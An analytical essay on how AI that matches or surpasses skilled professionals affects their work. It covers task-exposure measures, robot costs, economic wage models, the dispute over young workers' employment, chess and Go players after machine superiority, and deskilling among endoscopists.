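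A professional who copied a program's openings would score well on this measure, because a similar program assigns the scores. Copying is still an improvement if the moves win games, which they generally do, but the scores can't distinguish understanding from memory. Comparing professionals' games with those of programs is also difficult, because lopsided games can look more complicated than close ones. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports that the programs' games ended with an average lead of 109 points, far more than is usual between professionals, so the researchers compared games with similar margins.

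Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach ideas from AlphaZero directly to chess grandmasters. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's neural network that distinguished the plans it preferred from plausible alternatives. Each pattern was a candidate concept.
2. They discarded concepts that already appeared in human games, and those that a weaker version of the network could not learn from examples.
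3. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then showed them AlphaZero's choices, and finally set them new positions based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Four people are too few to say how large the benefit is, and some of the gain may have come from practice with that type of puzzle. But they were already among the best players alive, and most people at that level improve slowly, if at all. Elite debaters gained little from coaching with the AI that had beaten them, perhaps because coaching can't teach people to match the AI's speed.

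The second step also limits what we can learn from the experiment about superhuman knowledge in general. Schut and colleagues kept only what a weaker network could learn, so they selected the ideas most likely to be teachable. Some of what makes AlphaZero strong may have no short explanation, and a grandmaster could then benefit from it only by looking up the program's move.

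## Which tasks done by people are exposed?

According to the 2018 report, any task for which people or animals use intelligence could be a target for AI. That claim applies equally to data entry and midwifery and gives no dates, so someone choosing a career at 18 can't use it to tell which tasks are more exposed or how soon.

Economists have therefore built narrower measures. They mostly start from a list of the tasks in each occupation and estimate how far current AI could do or speed up each one.

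### The standard score

The dominant measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper that a journal published the following year. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes what workers in each occupation do. The version they used had 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.
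2. For each task, judge whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality. Quality is equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.
3. Label the task E1 if a language model alone would be enough, E2 if it would take further software built on the model, and E0 if neither would do it.
4. Give the occupation a score equal to its share of E1 tasks plus half its share of E2 tasks.

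score = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, with four in E1, six in E2 and ten in E0. Its score is (4 + 0.5 × 6) / 20, or 0.35. (Eloundou and colleagues also count an occupation's core tasks double, which this example ignores.) A score of 0.35 does not mean that AI will do 35% of the work. Seven E1 tasks and no E2 tasks would produce the same score, as would 14 E2 tasks and no E1 tasks. Workers in the first case could feel the effect after buying a chatbot subscription, while those in the second would have to wait for new software to be written.

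The researchers and a group of OpenAI's contract annotators labelled the work activities, and GPT-4 labelled every task separately. People and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1. Much of that agreement could be chance, because only about 15% of tasks were in E1, and two raters who each gave that label to 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). The correlation between people's and GPT-4's E1 labels was only 0.22. Agreement was better on whole occupations, where disagreements about individual tasks partly cancel out.

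Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where AI could affect at least 10% of the tasks, and about 19% were in occupations where it could affect at least half. A language model alone could halve the time needed for about 15% of tasks, and additional software would raise that share to between 47% and 56%. Exposure was high in jobs that relied on writing and programming and low in those that relied on science and critical thinking. These estimates date from early 2023, when the public version of ChatGPT ran on models that are now very old. What AI systems have since done in mathematics makes the low exposure estimates less reassuring for scientists.

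Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations. They also doubted whether a job always breaks down cleanly into tasks, since some of the skill may lie in knowing which task to do next. If jobs don't break down this way, they wrote, their analysis would be largely invalid.

### Measures built on abilities and on use

An older approach uses O\*NET's records of how much each occupation depends on abilities such as written comprehension or finger dexterity. Edward Felten and his co-authors linked these abilities to the areas where AI was improving, so an occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that AI also has. This method is easy to apply to every occupation, but it treats a tax adviser's reading comprehension and a hostage negotiator's as the same thing, and nobody can check its scores against finished work.

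*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares the 2021 version of the ability index with the 2023 score and warns that they cover different technology, even when statistically adjusted to a common scale. The two do overlap. Eloundou and colleagues found that earlier measures of this sort, combined with wages, explained 60% to 72% of the variation in their own measure.

AI companies can also look at what people do with their products. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts as covered if it was feasible according to the 2023 score and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does with little human involvement get full weight, and tasks that people do together with Claude get half. Anthropic then averages across an occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

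Claude covered far fewer tasks than the 2023 score rated feasible. In computing and mathematical occupations, the score rated 94% of tasks feasible, and Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry clerks had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had none. Some of the gap comes from law and habit. The score counts authorising a prescription refill as fully exposed, and a model could speed it up, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

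Usage data have their own faults. Claude's records don't include a lawyer's work in a specialised legal program. Deciding which task a conversation belongs to is also hard. *Working with AI* (2025) assigns each conversation with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to every work activity it touches, whereas an early study of Claude's records gave each conversation a single task. Counting use alone also ignores whether the AI succeeded. When Anthropic included Claude's success rate in its January 2026 report, exposure looked different across occupations, because Claude failed more often on tasks that take people longer.

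Surveys of workers are the best check on the companies' records. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of Americans which tasks they use AI for. They found that in 80% of occupations, and for 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of workers used it. But the share of workers using it reached half for fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed, where one of the researchers works. People doing very similar jobs differed a great deal in their use of AI. Occupation-level scores can't capture these differences because everyone in an occupation gets the same score.

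### Where the measures disagree

The largest disagreements come from the half weight for E2, which Eloundou and colleagues chose to account for the extra investment such software needs. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) varied this weight. They also built a new index by giving seven recent language models an updated version of the 2023 test. The models received news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions for each task, and the researchers weighted the models' answers to fit Claude's usage records. The table shows how many American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

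| Weight given to E2 tasks | Workers, GPT-4's 2023 labels (millions) | Workers, 2026 index (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The 2023 count ranges from 5.5 million to 74.1 million depending on the weight given to E2 tasks, those that need further software, even though the task labels stay the same. The count changes so sharply because an occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks scores exactly the E2 weight, so it crosses the 0.5 threshold when the weight does. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, since it reflects how much credit to give today for software that doesn't exist yet. That seems right for a count of present exposure, but evidence could help with a forecast, because one could check how many of the 2023 E2 tasks now have the software.

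The 2026 index also changed the scores of some occupations a lot. Market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The falls were largest in jobs that involve physical work or live interaction. Average exposure fell from about 0.35 to 0.25 between the two indexes, even though AI had improved greatly, because the new models were less likely to count software that nobody had built.

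The instructions given to the models matter nearly as much as the AI being rated. When the seven models saw only the job and the task, and the researchers weighted them equally, their labels placed 69 million workers above the line. When the models also had the news reports and workplace descriptions, and more detailed instructions for reasoning about each task, the figure fell to 39 million. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which builds a British index from the ratings of nine language models, accounts for this by including the models' disagreement in its margins of error. It also reports an objection from Lambert and Schindler that exposure scores can't separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary office software and remote work, because the same jobs score high on all three.

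### How well the 2023 score predicted later use

The 2023 score did very well by one test. Anthropic found that 97% of the Claude use it recorded was on tasks the score rated feasible. If use had been spread evenly across all tasks, the figure would have been about 55%, the share that GPT-4 had labelled feasible. E1 tasks made up under 14% of the total but 68% of Claude's use.

Those shares depend heavily on a few popular tasks. Coding made up 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder. Mouchel and colleagues instead counted each task once. They compared pairs of tasks, one that people visibly used Claude for and one that they did not, and measured how often the 2023 score was higher for the task in use. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score was right 77% of the time across all tasks, but only 54% of the time among the tasks it had rated feasible. The newer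 models' ratings were right between 64% and 67% of the time for that same group.

Even the 77% makes the 2023 score look better than it should, because Anthropic's measure leaves out any AI use on tasks the score marked E0. The measure therefore can't show where the score wrongly marked a task E0. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* likewise argues that such hybrid measures are not independent evidence of adoption when they are partly built from the score they seem to confirm.

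Across whole occupations, the correlation between the 2023 score and observed exposure was 0.64, so the score accounted for about 41% of the variation. Bick and colleagues, whose survey doesn't depend on the score, found that exposure measures explained about half of the variation in AI use across workers. So the 2023 score was good at ruling tasks out but poor at predicting which of the remaining tasks people would hand to AI first. It was informative about bartenders and programmers, but much less so about the large number of office workers in between.

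### What changes when AI passes the best people

None of these measures shows whether AI outperforms the best practitioners. The 2023 score measures whether AI saves time at equal quality. Suppose a tax memo takes an adviser ten hours, and with a model's draft she can produce one just as good in five. The task is in E1 and scores 1, the maximum. If a later model takes two minutes to write a better memo than any adviser could, the score is still 1.

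The labels put a task in E0 if the tool lowers quality, but they have no category for a rise in quality. A task therefore counts as unexposed if the tool gives a much better result in the same amount of time. In the trial of GPT-4 on treatment decisions, for example, doctors who had the model scored higher but took slightly longer, so a strict reading of the test would mark those tasks as unexposed.

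A system can outperform professionals and still fail the test because someone has to review its work. On GDPval, running GPT-5 and reviewing its output took about 28% of the time a professional needed to do the task by hand. If the professional redoes the task whenever the output is poor, the output must be good enough at least 78% of the time (0.50 + 0.28) to halve her total time. By February 2026, the best model had matched or beaten professionals in 74% of comparisons. If those outputs count as good enough and reviewing takes the same time, that model would narrowly miss E1.

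Superiority has two effects that the exposure scores leave out. The first is that tasks people do badly, or not at all, become worth doing. O\*NET lists what workers do now, so it omits tasks that nobody does. Suppose a small importer could recover $8,000 in overpaid duty by finding the right exemption, but a wrong claim brings a $3,000 penalty. A specialist who picks the right exemption one time in four would lose the firm $250 on average (0.25 × 8,000 − 0.75 × 3,000), even if he worked for nothing. A system that is right half the time would gain it $2,500 on average. The firm never employed anyone to do this, so no worker's exposure score changes, even though there is now a market for the task. OpenAI's attempt on about 4,000 mathematical problems at once is a real example, because no mathematics department could have tried it.

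AI can do the same thing just by being cheap, and most of the current evidence is of that kind. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that sessions with coding agents among Anthropic's non-technical staff rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. One sales representative built his team a dashboard and a sales pipeline in three or four hours. A professional programmer would probably have done it better, but none was going to be assigned to it. In a survey of about 9,700 regular users of Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. They were enthusiasts rating a product they had chosen, so these percentages are probably too high. Still, nearly as many people reported gains in scope as in speed, and the score covers only speed.

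The other effect is on the expert's check. The 2023 test assumes that a person still does the task, but faster with help. In the tax example, the adviser spends the remaining five hours largely on reading and correcting the model's work. Those hours add something while the model is about as good as she is. Once the model is so much better that her corrections make the work worse on average, an employer has a reason to drop the check, and her remaining hours would go too. The task's score is 1 whether AI saves half of her time or all of it.

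The volume of AI work may weaken human review before AI's superiority does. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced, so they read less and built tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case because it makes the agents and has staff who know them unusually well, but other firms that hand over this much work will also have more output than their staff can reasonably read.

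Human review of an AI system's work remains valuable where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, or where someone may be trying to fool the system. It also has legal value if the law requires a signature. The signature protects the client by providing someone to sue, even when the signer doesn't make the work more accurate.

### Physical work

Language models can't lift a patient or fix a boiler, which is why most exposure scores put manual jobs near the bottom. Robots change this ranking less than headlines suggest. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) applies a similar method to machines that sense and act by themselves. According to Dagens PS' *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter*, Anthropic's model Claude did some of the judging, so the results have the same weaknesses as other scores produced by a language model.

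Physical tasks take up 46% of American working time. Robots can already do 74% of these tasks in some setting, which amounts to 34% of all work. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports that robots can do 49.8% of physical tasks only in a place built around the machine, such as an assembly line. Another 26.3% are beyond any current robot, mostly because they need fine handling or balance. Robots can do the remaining 24% or so in a tidy warehouse or out in the world. Taxi drivers are the most exposed occupation. Nurses and general repairers are among the less exposed, because robots can do little of their work even in tightly controlled surroundings.

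Price is a bigger obstacle to replacing people with robots than ability is. Robots compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. Hand packing is one of the few jobs where they do, with a robot costing about $45,400 a year and a worker $49,000. Robots that replace welders, cleaners and dishwashers cost between 3.8 and almost six times as much as the workers. 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint, and automating all of that makes the robot about five times as expensive as the worker.

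Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling by 3% a year, robots will be competitive on 10% of tasks in 40 years. By then they would cost about 30% of what they do now (0.97⁴⁰). If prices fell by 10% a year, they would reach that level in about 12 years. The estimate assumes that the past rate of decline continues, so it would be a poor guide if humanoid robots became a mass product, which several large companies are trying to bring about.

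### Work that nobody can mark, and work that has to be a person's

About 80% of American working time is within reach of either language models or robots. Anthropic describes the rest as highly interpersonal work or work that needs physical skills robots lack. When its survey asked Claude users what AI would never be able to do in their jobs, they most often named judgement and a grasp of the particular situation. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do today about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The experienced workers may know about parts of the job that beginners haven't met yet, or they may be protecting their pride.

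A task that depends on judgement can score high on exposure even if nobody can check the result. A strategy memo takes half as long with a model's draft, whether or not anyone can tell a brilliant strategy from a plausible one. But AI is slower to surpass the best people at tasks where the results can't be checked. A senior consultant's work may therefore be heavily exposed to AI that saves time but, for a good while, much less exposed to AI that does the work better than she does.

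Some tasks, such as playing for the world chess title, are worth doing because a person does them. A condolence letter loses most of its point if the bereaved family learns that a program wrote it. The 2023 test allows for this by counting quality as equal only if the recipient wouldn't "notice or care" that a model had helped, so a task is rated E0 when people do care. On that reading, whether the AI-made beauty advertisements were exposed depended on whether customers knew AI had made them.

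Preferences of that sort may fade as people get used to AI, or grow stronger as human work becomes scarcer. Legal requirements are firmer. Anthropic gives representing a client in court as an example of a task beyond AI's reach, but models already draft legal arguments, and in many courts the more immediate obstacle is that only a licensed person may present them. A legislature could remove that obstacle in a single session, though, whatever models can do by then.

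## What happens to skilled professionals when AI passes the best of them?

The effect of AI on a profession depends on which professionals it has surpassed. A system that is about as good as the average professional helps beginners most, because it supplies what they haven't learned yet. Once a system is better than the best professional, nobody has an advantage over it in skill. People can then earn a living only from work that isn't worth using the system for, from tasks it can't do, or from customers who want a person. Most of the evidence so far concerns AI near the average level. Outside games, economists rely mainly on theory to predict what happens once AI surpasses the best professionals.

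### When AI is about as good as the average professional

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond ran the best-known early study, in which a software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, summarises the 2023 version, which covered 5,179 agents. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled resolved 34% more, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. The less skilled agents also began writing more like the best ones, which suggests that the assistant was spreading the best agents' habits.

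Later studies have not always found that the gap narrows. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. On tasks that suited the model, the weaker half improved by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Nicholas Otis and his co-authors gave an AI adviser to small-business owners in Kenya and found that the stronger businesses did better with it and the weaker ones did worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, AI improved the tone of customer service without solving more customer problems, and disrupted the work of the best agents. Novices seem to catch up when the AI gives them a good answer, but not when they have to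 judge whether its advice is good.

Helping novices may also reduce the number a firm needs. If each new agent resolves 34% more problems and the number of customers stays the same, the firm needs about 75% as many new agents (1 / 1.34). It will hire more only if better or cheaper service attracts enough extra customers.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing

Once AI is better than every professional at every task in the job, people can still be useful because of comparative advantage, which means being relatively less bad at one task than at others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tax firm's work consists of writing memos and interviewing clients:

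| One day's work | Memos | or interviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on one computer | 10 | 20 |
| Human adviser | 1 | 8 |

The AI system is better than the adviser at both interviews and memos. But it could write half a memo in the time it takes to do one interview, while she could write only an eighth of a memo in the time an interview takes her. If she does eight interviews in a day, she frees 0.4 of a computer's day (8/20), in which the system writes four more memos. Her day is therefore worth four memos to the firm, although she could write only one herself. She keeps a job, but it may not be the one she trained for, since the firm wants her for interviews and her skill at memos now earns her nothing.

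The same numbers limit her pay. The firm can replace her with 0.4 of a computer's day, so it won't pay her more than that costs. If a day of computing costs $500, her limit is $200, and if the price falls to $50, her limit falls to $20. If the firm has idle computers that cost nothing to run, her limit is zero. Comparative advantage guarantees her something useful to do only while computing is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee her a wage she can live on.

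Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns this limit into a theory of the whole economy. He assumes that computers can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Where AI systems do the same work as people, wages settle at:

wage = A × CEU

A is what one extra unit of computing adds to the economy's output. CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing needed to replace a worker at whichever of her tasks takes the most. Replacing the adviser takes 0.4 units for interviews and 0.1 for memos, so her CEU is 0.4. Restrepo shows that A settles at a positive value, because extra computing always has some other productive use. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

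Restrepo argues that an essential task left entirely to people would hold back everything else, so people would not specialise in some essential kind of work and leave the rest to machines, the way trading countries divide up production. If machines produced ever more of everything except nursing, nursing would become so valuable that automating it would be worthwhile, however much computing that took. Only work that the economy can grow without, such as live performance or hospitality, might stay entirely human. Even there wages are capped, since employers would automate the work if people charged more than the computing would cost.

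*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines become able to do more complex tasks. In the model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that keeps rising. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by pushing workers into the remaining tasks. New machines and buildings raise wages again by giving those workers more to work with. If automation outpaces this investment, wages can fall sharply while there are still tasks that only people can do.

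In one economic model's simulations, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, whether that takes 20 years or five. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages fall and later recover as investment catches up. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages rise forever. Nobody knows how complex the hardest human tasks are, so the model can't show which of these outcomes to expect.

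Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, which seems to contradict a collapse. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, he argues, so competitive employers must pay them at least that much as a group. But the earlier economy in his proof has no computing, while Korinek and Suh's workers already benefit from machines at the start and so have more to lose. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if workers also need scarce resources such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. His result also covers only total wages, so surgeons could lose most of their income while other workers gained.

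The wage limit disappears wherever employers can't use a machine at any price. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if a machine knew them perfectly, never tired and matched the world's best therapists. He is probably right about many services that people now think of as personal, though not about work that the law reserves for people.

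The speed of the change also matters to mid-career professionals. If limited computing power sets the pace, Restrepo expects people to move gradually out of automated tasks and wages to change without sudden jumps. If computing power is plentiful and new methods set the pace, people whose tasks can't yet be automated would earn high wages until a method arrives, and then their pay would drop abruptly.

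### Which part of the job AI takes over

These models describe an economy in which AI can do everything. Long before that, AI may be better than any professional at some of a job's tasks and bad at others. The effect on pay then depends on which tasks it takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines about 300 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When automation removed the easy tasks, the remaining job demanded more expertise, so wages rose but fewer people could do it. Removing the expert tasks let more people do the job, so wages fell and employment grew.

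Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with the problems that needed judgement, and their wages rose as their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with more of the physical handling of goods, and their wages fell as their numbers grew. If AI writes better tax memos than any adviser and leaves advisers to chase missing receipts, they are in the position of the inventory clerks. Counting how many of their tasks AI can do would not distinguish this from a case where AI chases the receipts and advisers write the memos.

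In some jobs, failing at one task can ruin the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a job has five tasks that must all go right, and a professional gets each right 90% of the time. The job succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If AI takes over four of the tasks and gets each right 99% of the time, the job succeeds 86% of the time (0.99⁴ × 0.9).

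The professional's remaining task has become more valuable, because raising her success rate on it from 90% to 95% now adds 4.8 percentage points to the success rate of the whole job, compared with 3.3 before. She also has more time for it. This is a good reason to expect partial automation to raise the pay of some experts, but only until AI reaches 99% on the fifth task too. After that, leaving the task to her would lower the job's success rate from 95% to 86%.

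Radiology seems to be a profession in which the tasks left to humans have kept their value. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in the magazine Works in Progress, reported that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. They spent only about a third of their time interpreting images, and hospitals ordered more scans as scanning became quicker. Insurers and regulators still wanted a doctor to be responsible for the reading. Many of the AI programs on sale covered only one or a few conditions, so radiology also shows that a profession can thrive for years while AI cannot do the whole task.

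Translators have done worse. *Lost in Translation* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American areas where people used Google Translate more or less, and estimated that machine translation had prevented about 28,000 new translation jobs between 2010 and 2023, although translator employment still grew. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of the translators who responded said they had already lost work to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

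The difference probably depends on whether people can use the machine's output directly. A customer who wants to understand a menu or a product manual doesn't need a translator to approve the machine's version, and a clumsy sentence does little harm, but a patient can't act on a scan without a doctor. Literary and legal translation are closer to radiology, so the average for all translators may hide large differences between them.

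### The dispute over young workers

The most prominent evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in the other three fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

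Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay showed little adjustment. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as a helper.

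The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, so I'm cautious about reading the age pattern as proof that AI can replace only beginners. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group within four years, so a fall in hiring shows up there quickly, while a 45-year-old who keeps her job looks unaffected even if nobody would hire her now. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that job-finding and job-switching rates fell more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, which fits the possibility that older workers would also find it harder to get hired.

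Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Some of the divergence between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains the fall in junior workers' share of hires better than AI does. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The same office jobs tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations. Taken separately, higher exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When they included both, the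 effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

They explain why remote work would hurt beginners by treating a junior as an investment. In their model, the value of a junior to the firm is:

V(junior) = (output − wage + λ × V(senior)) / (r + λ + δ)

Suppose a junior costs a firm $10,000 a year more than she produces, after subtracting the time seniors spend supervising her, and a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm. Juniors become seniors at a yearly rate λ of 0.2 and leave at a rate δ of 0.15, and the firm discounts the future at an interest rate r of 0.05. The junior is then worth (0.2 × 100,000 − 10,000) / (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.15), or $25,000. If she learns half as fast because she works from home, λ falls to 0.1 and she is worth nothing to the firm. Remote work also makes supervision take more time, which lowers her value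 further.

The timing partly supports this explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on the study, points out that the junior share of new hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026) instead blame the 2022 rise in interest rates, the sharpest in four decades. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

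Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, partly using Lambert and Schindler's data, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Brynjolfsson's team also counts how many young people firms employ, while Lambert and Schindler measure the share of new hires that goes to juniors. A firm that cut hiring equally at every level would reduce the first number without changing the second. I think remote work and interest rates explain much of the early fall in junior hiring, but they are less convincing as explanations for the growth of the gap since the summer of 2025. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they say they haven't ruled out strong effects of AI.

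Unemployment figures are weaker evidence that AI is shutting graduates out. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But Robert Fairlie and J. Wu found no significant increase relative to other groups, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) shows that unemployment also rose for young workers without degrees, who mostly work in jobs less exposed to AI. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the share of unemployed people coming from exposed occupations had not risen.

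These findings can be consistent with a 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so she adds to the gap but not to unemployment. If this were very common, the share of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree would have risen a lot, but EPI reports that it has risen only slightly in three years.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), however, describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level employment grew 12% in the two years after adoption. Fast-growing firms have more money for both software and staff, so this doesn't show that AI created the jobs, but it makes it less likely that heavy users of AI are the ones cutting entry-level jobs.

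Almost all of this evidence concerns systems that match or help junior staff, so we can learn little from it about what will happen to senior staff when AI is better than they are. If firms adjust by hiring fewer newcomers, the effect will appear late in a profession's records.

### Chess and Go after defeat

Professional chess and Go players have the longest experience of working in a field where machines are better than everyone. Chess has become much more popular since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in April 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, but such large growth suggests that strong programs haven't put people off. Online play, the pandemic, video streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* all helped.

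Some of the largest prizes in chess and Go have not kept up with inflation. The 1990 world chess championship match between Garry Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov had a prize fund of $3 million. The 2024 match between Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju had $2.5 million, about a third as much after inflation. New events such as the $1.5 million chess tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup have made up some of the difference. The Ing Cup, one of the richest Go tournaments, paid its winner $400,000 in both 1989 and 2024. Inflation had already halved the value of that prize by the time AlphaGo won in 2016, so AI isn't the obvious cause.

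Lee Sedol, who won one game of five against AlphaGo, retired in November 2019 at 36. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Most leading professionals kept playing. Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean who was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee, became the world's top player while studying intensively with AI programs.

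Lee's reason for leaving would also apply to professions outside games. Restrepo thinks an AGI economy would remove people's sense that others would miss their work if they stopped, even if wages were higher. A doctor who knows that a program would have made a better diagnosis might keep her salary but lose her pride in the work. Chess players seem to have replaced the goal of being the best in the world with that of being the best among people.

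Professional chess depends on rules that keep AI out. Tournaments sell a contest between people, so organisers ban engines and search players for hidden devices. A spectator who only wanted the best possible moves could watch two programs play for free. But a patient wants the right diagnosis and a company wants correct accounts, and neither cares much how hard the professional found the work. A hospital therefore has no similar reason to ban an AI that diagnoses better than its doctors.

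Contests also support few people. Chess prizes go to a few dozen players, and many other grandmasters earn their living by teaching, writing or streaming. If AI passed the best accountants, the rest could not make a living from contests. Chess coaching is a better comparison for a service like accounting. A free program already finds better moves than any coach, but people still pay coaches to explain the moves, choose what to practise and keep them at it. Nobody knows how much of that work coaches would keep if a program taught as well as it played.

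### Losing the skill

Professionals who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

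A drop of six percentage points in three months would be serious, since about a fifth of patients with detectable adenomas would go home undiagnosed. Given the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from about two points to about ten. But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients at random, so the later patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which is also lower than before. Since randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, a change in patients or workload probably explains part of the fall.

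Losing a skill matters little when the machine is reliable, cheap and available everywhere, and when nobody needs the skill to notice the machine's mistakes. Few people worry that accountants have become slower at long division. But hospitals still need doctors who can work without the AI when the system goes down or a new scanner causes it to make errors. Airlines deal with a similar problem by making pilots practise in simulators, and a hospital could have doctors do a share of examinations unaided. If the AI is better, though, some patients would receive a worse examination to keep the doctors in practice.

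### Who checks work that is better than the checker's

A reviewer who corrects a system better than herself can easily make its work worse, but she can still be useful in several ways.

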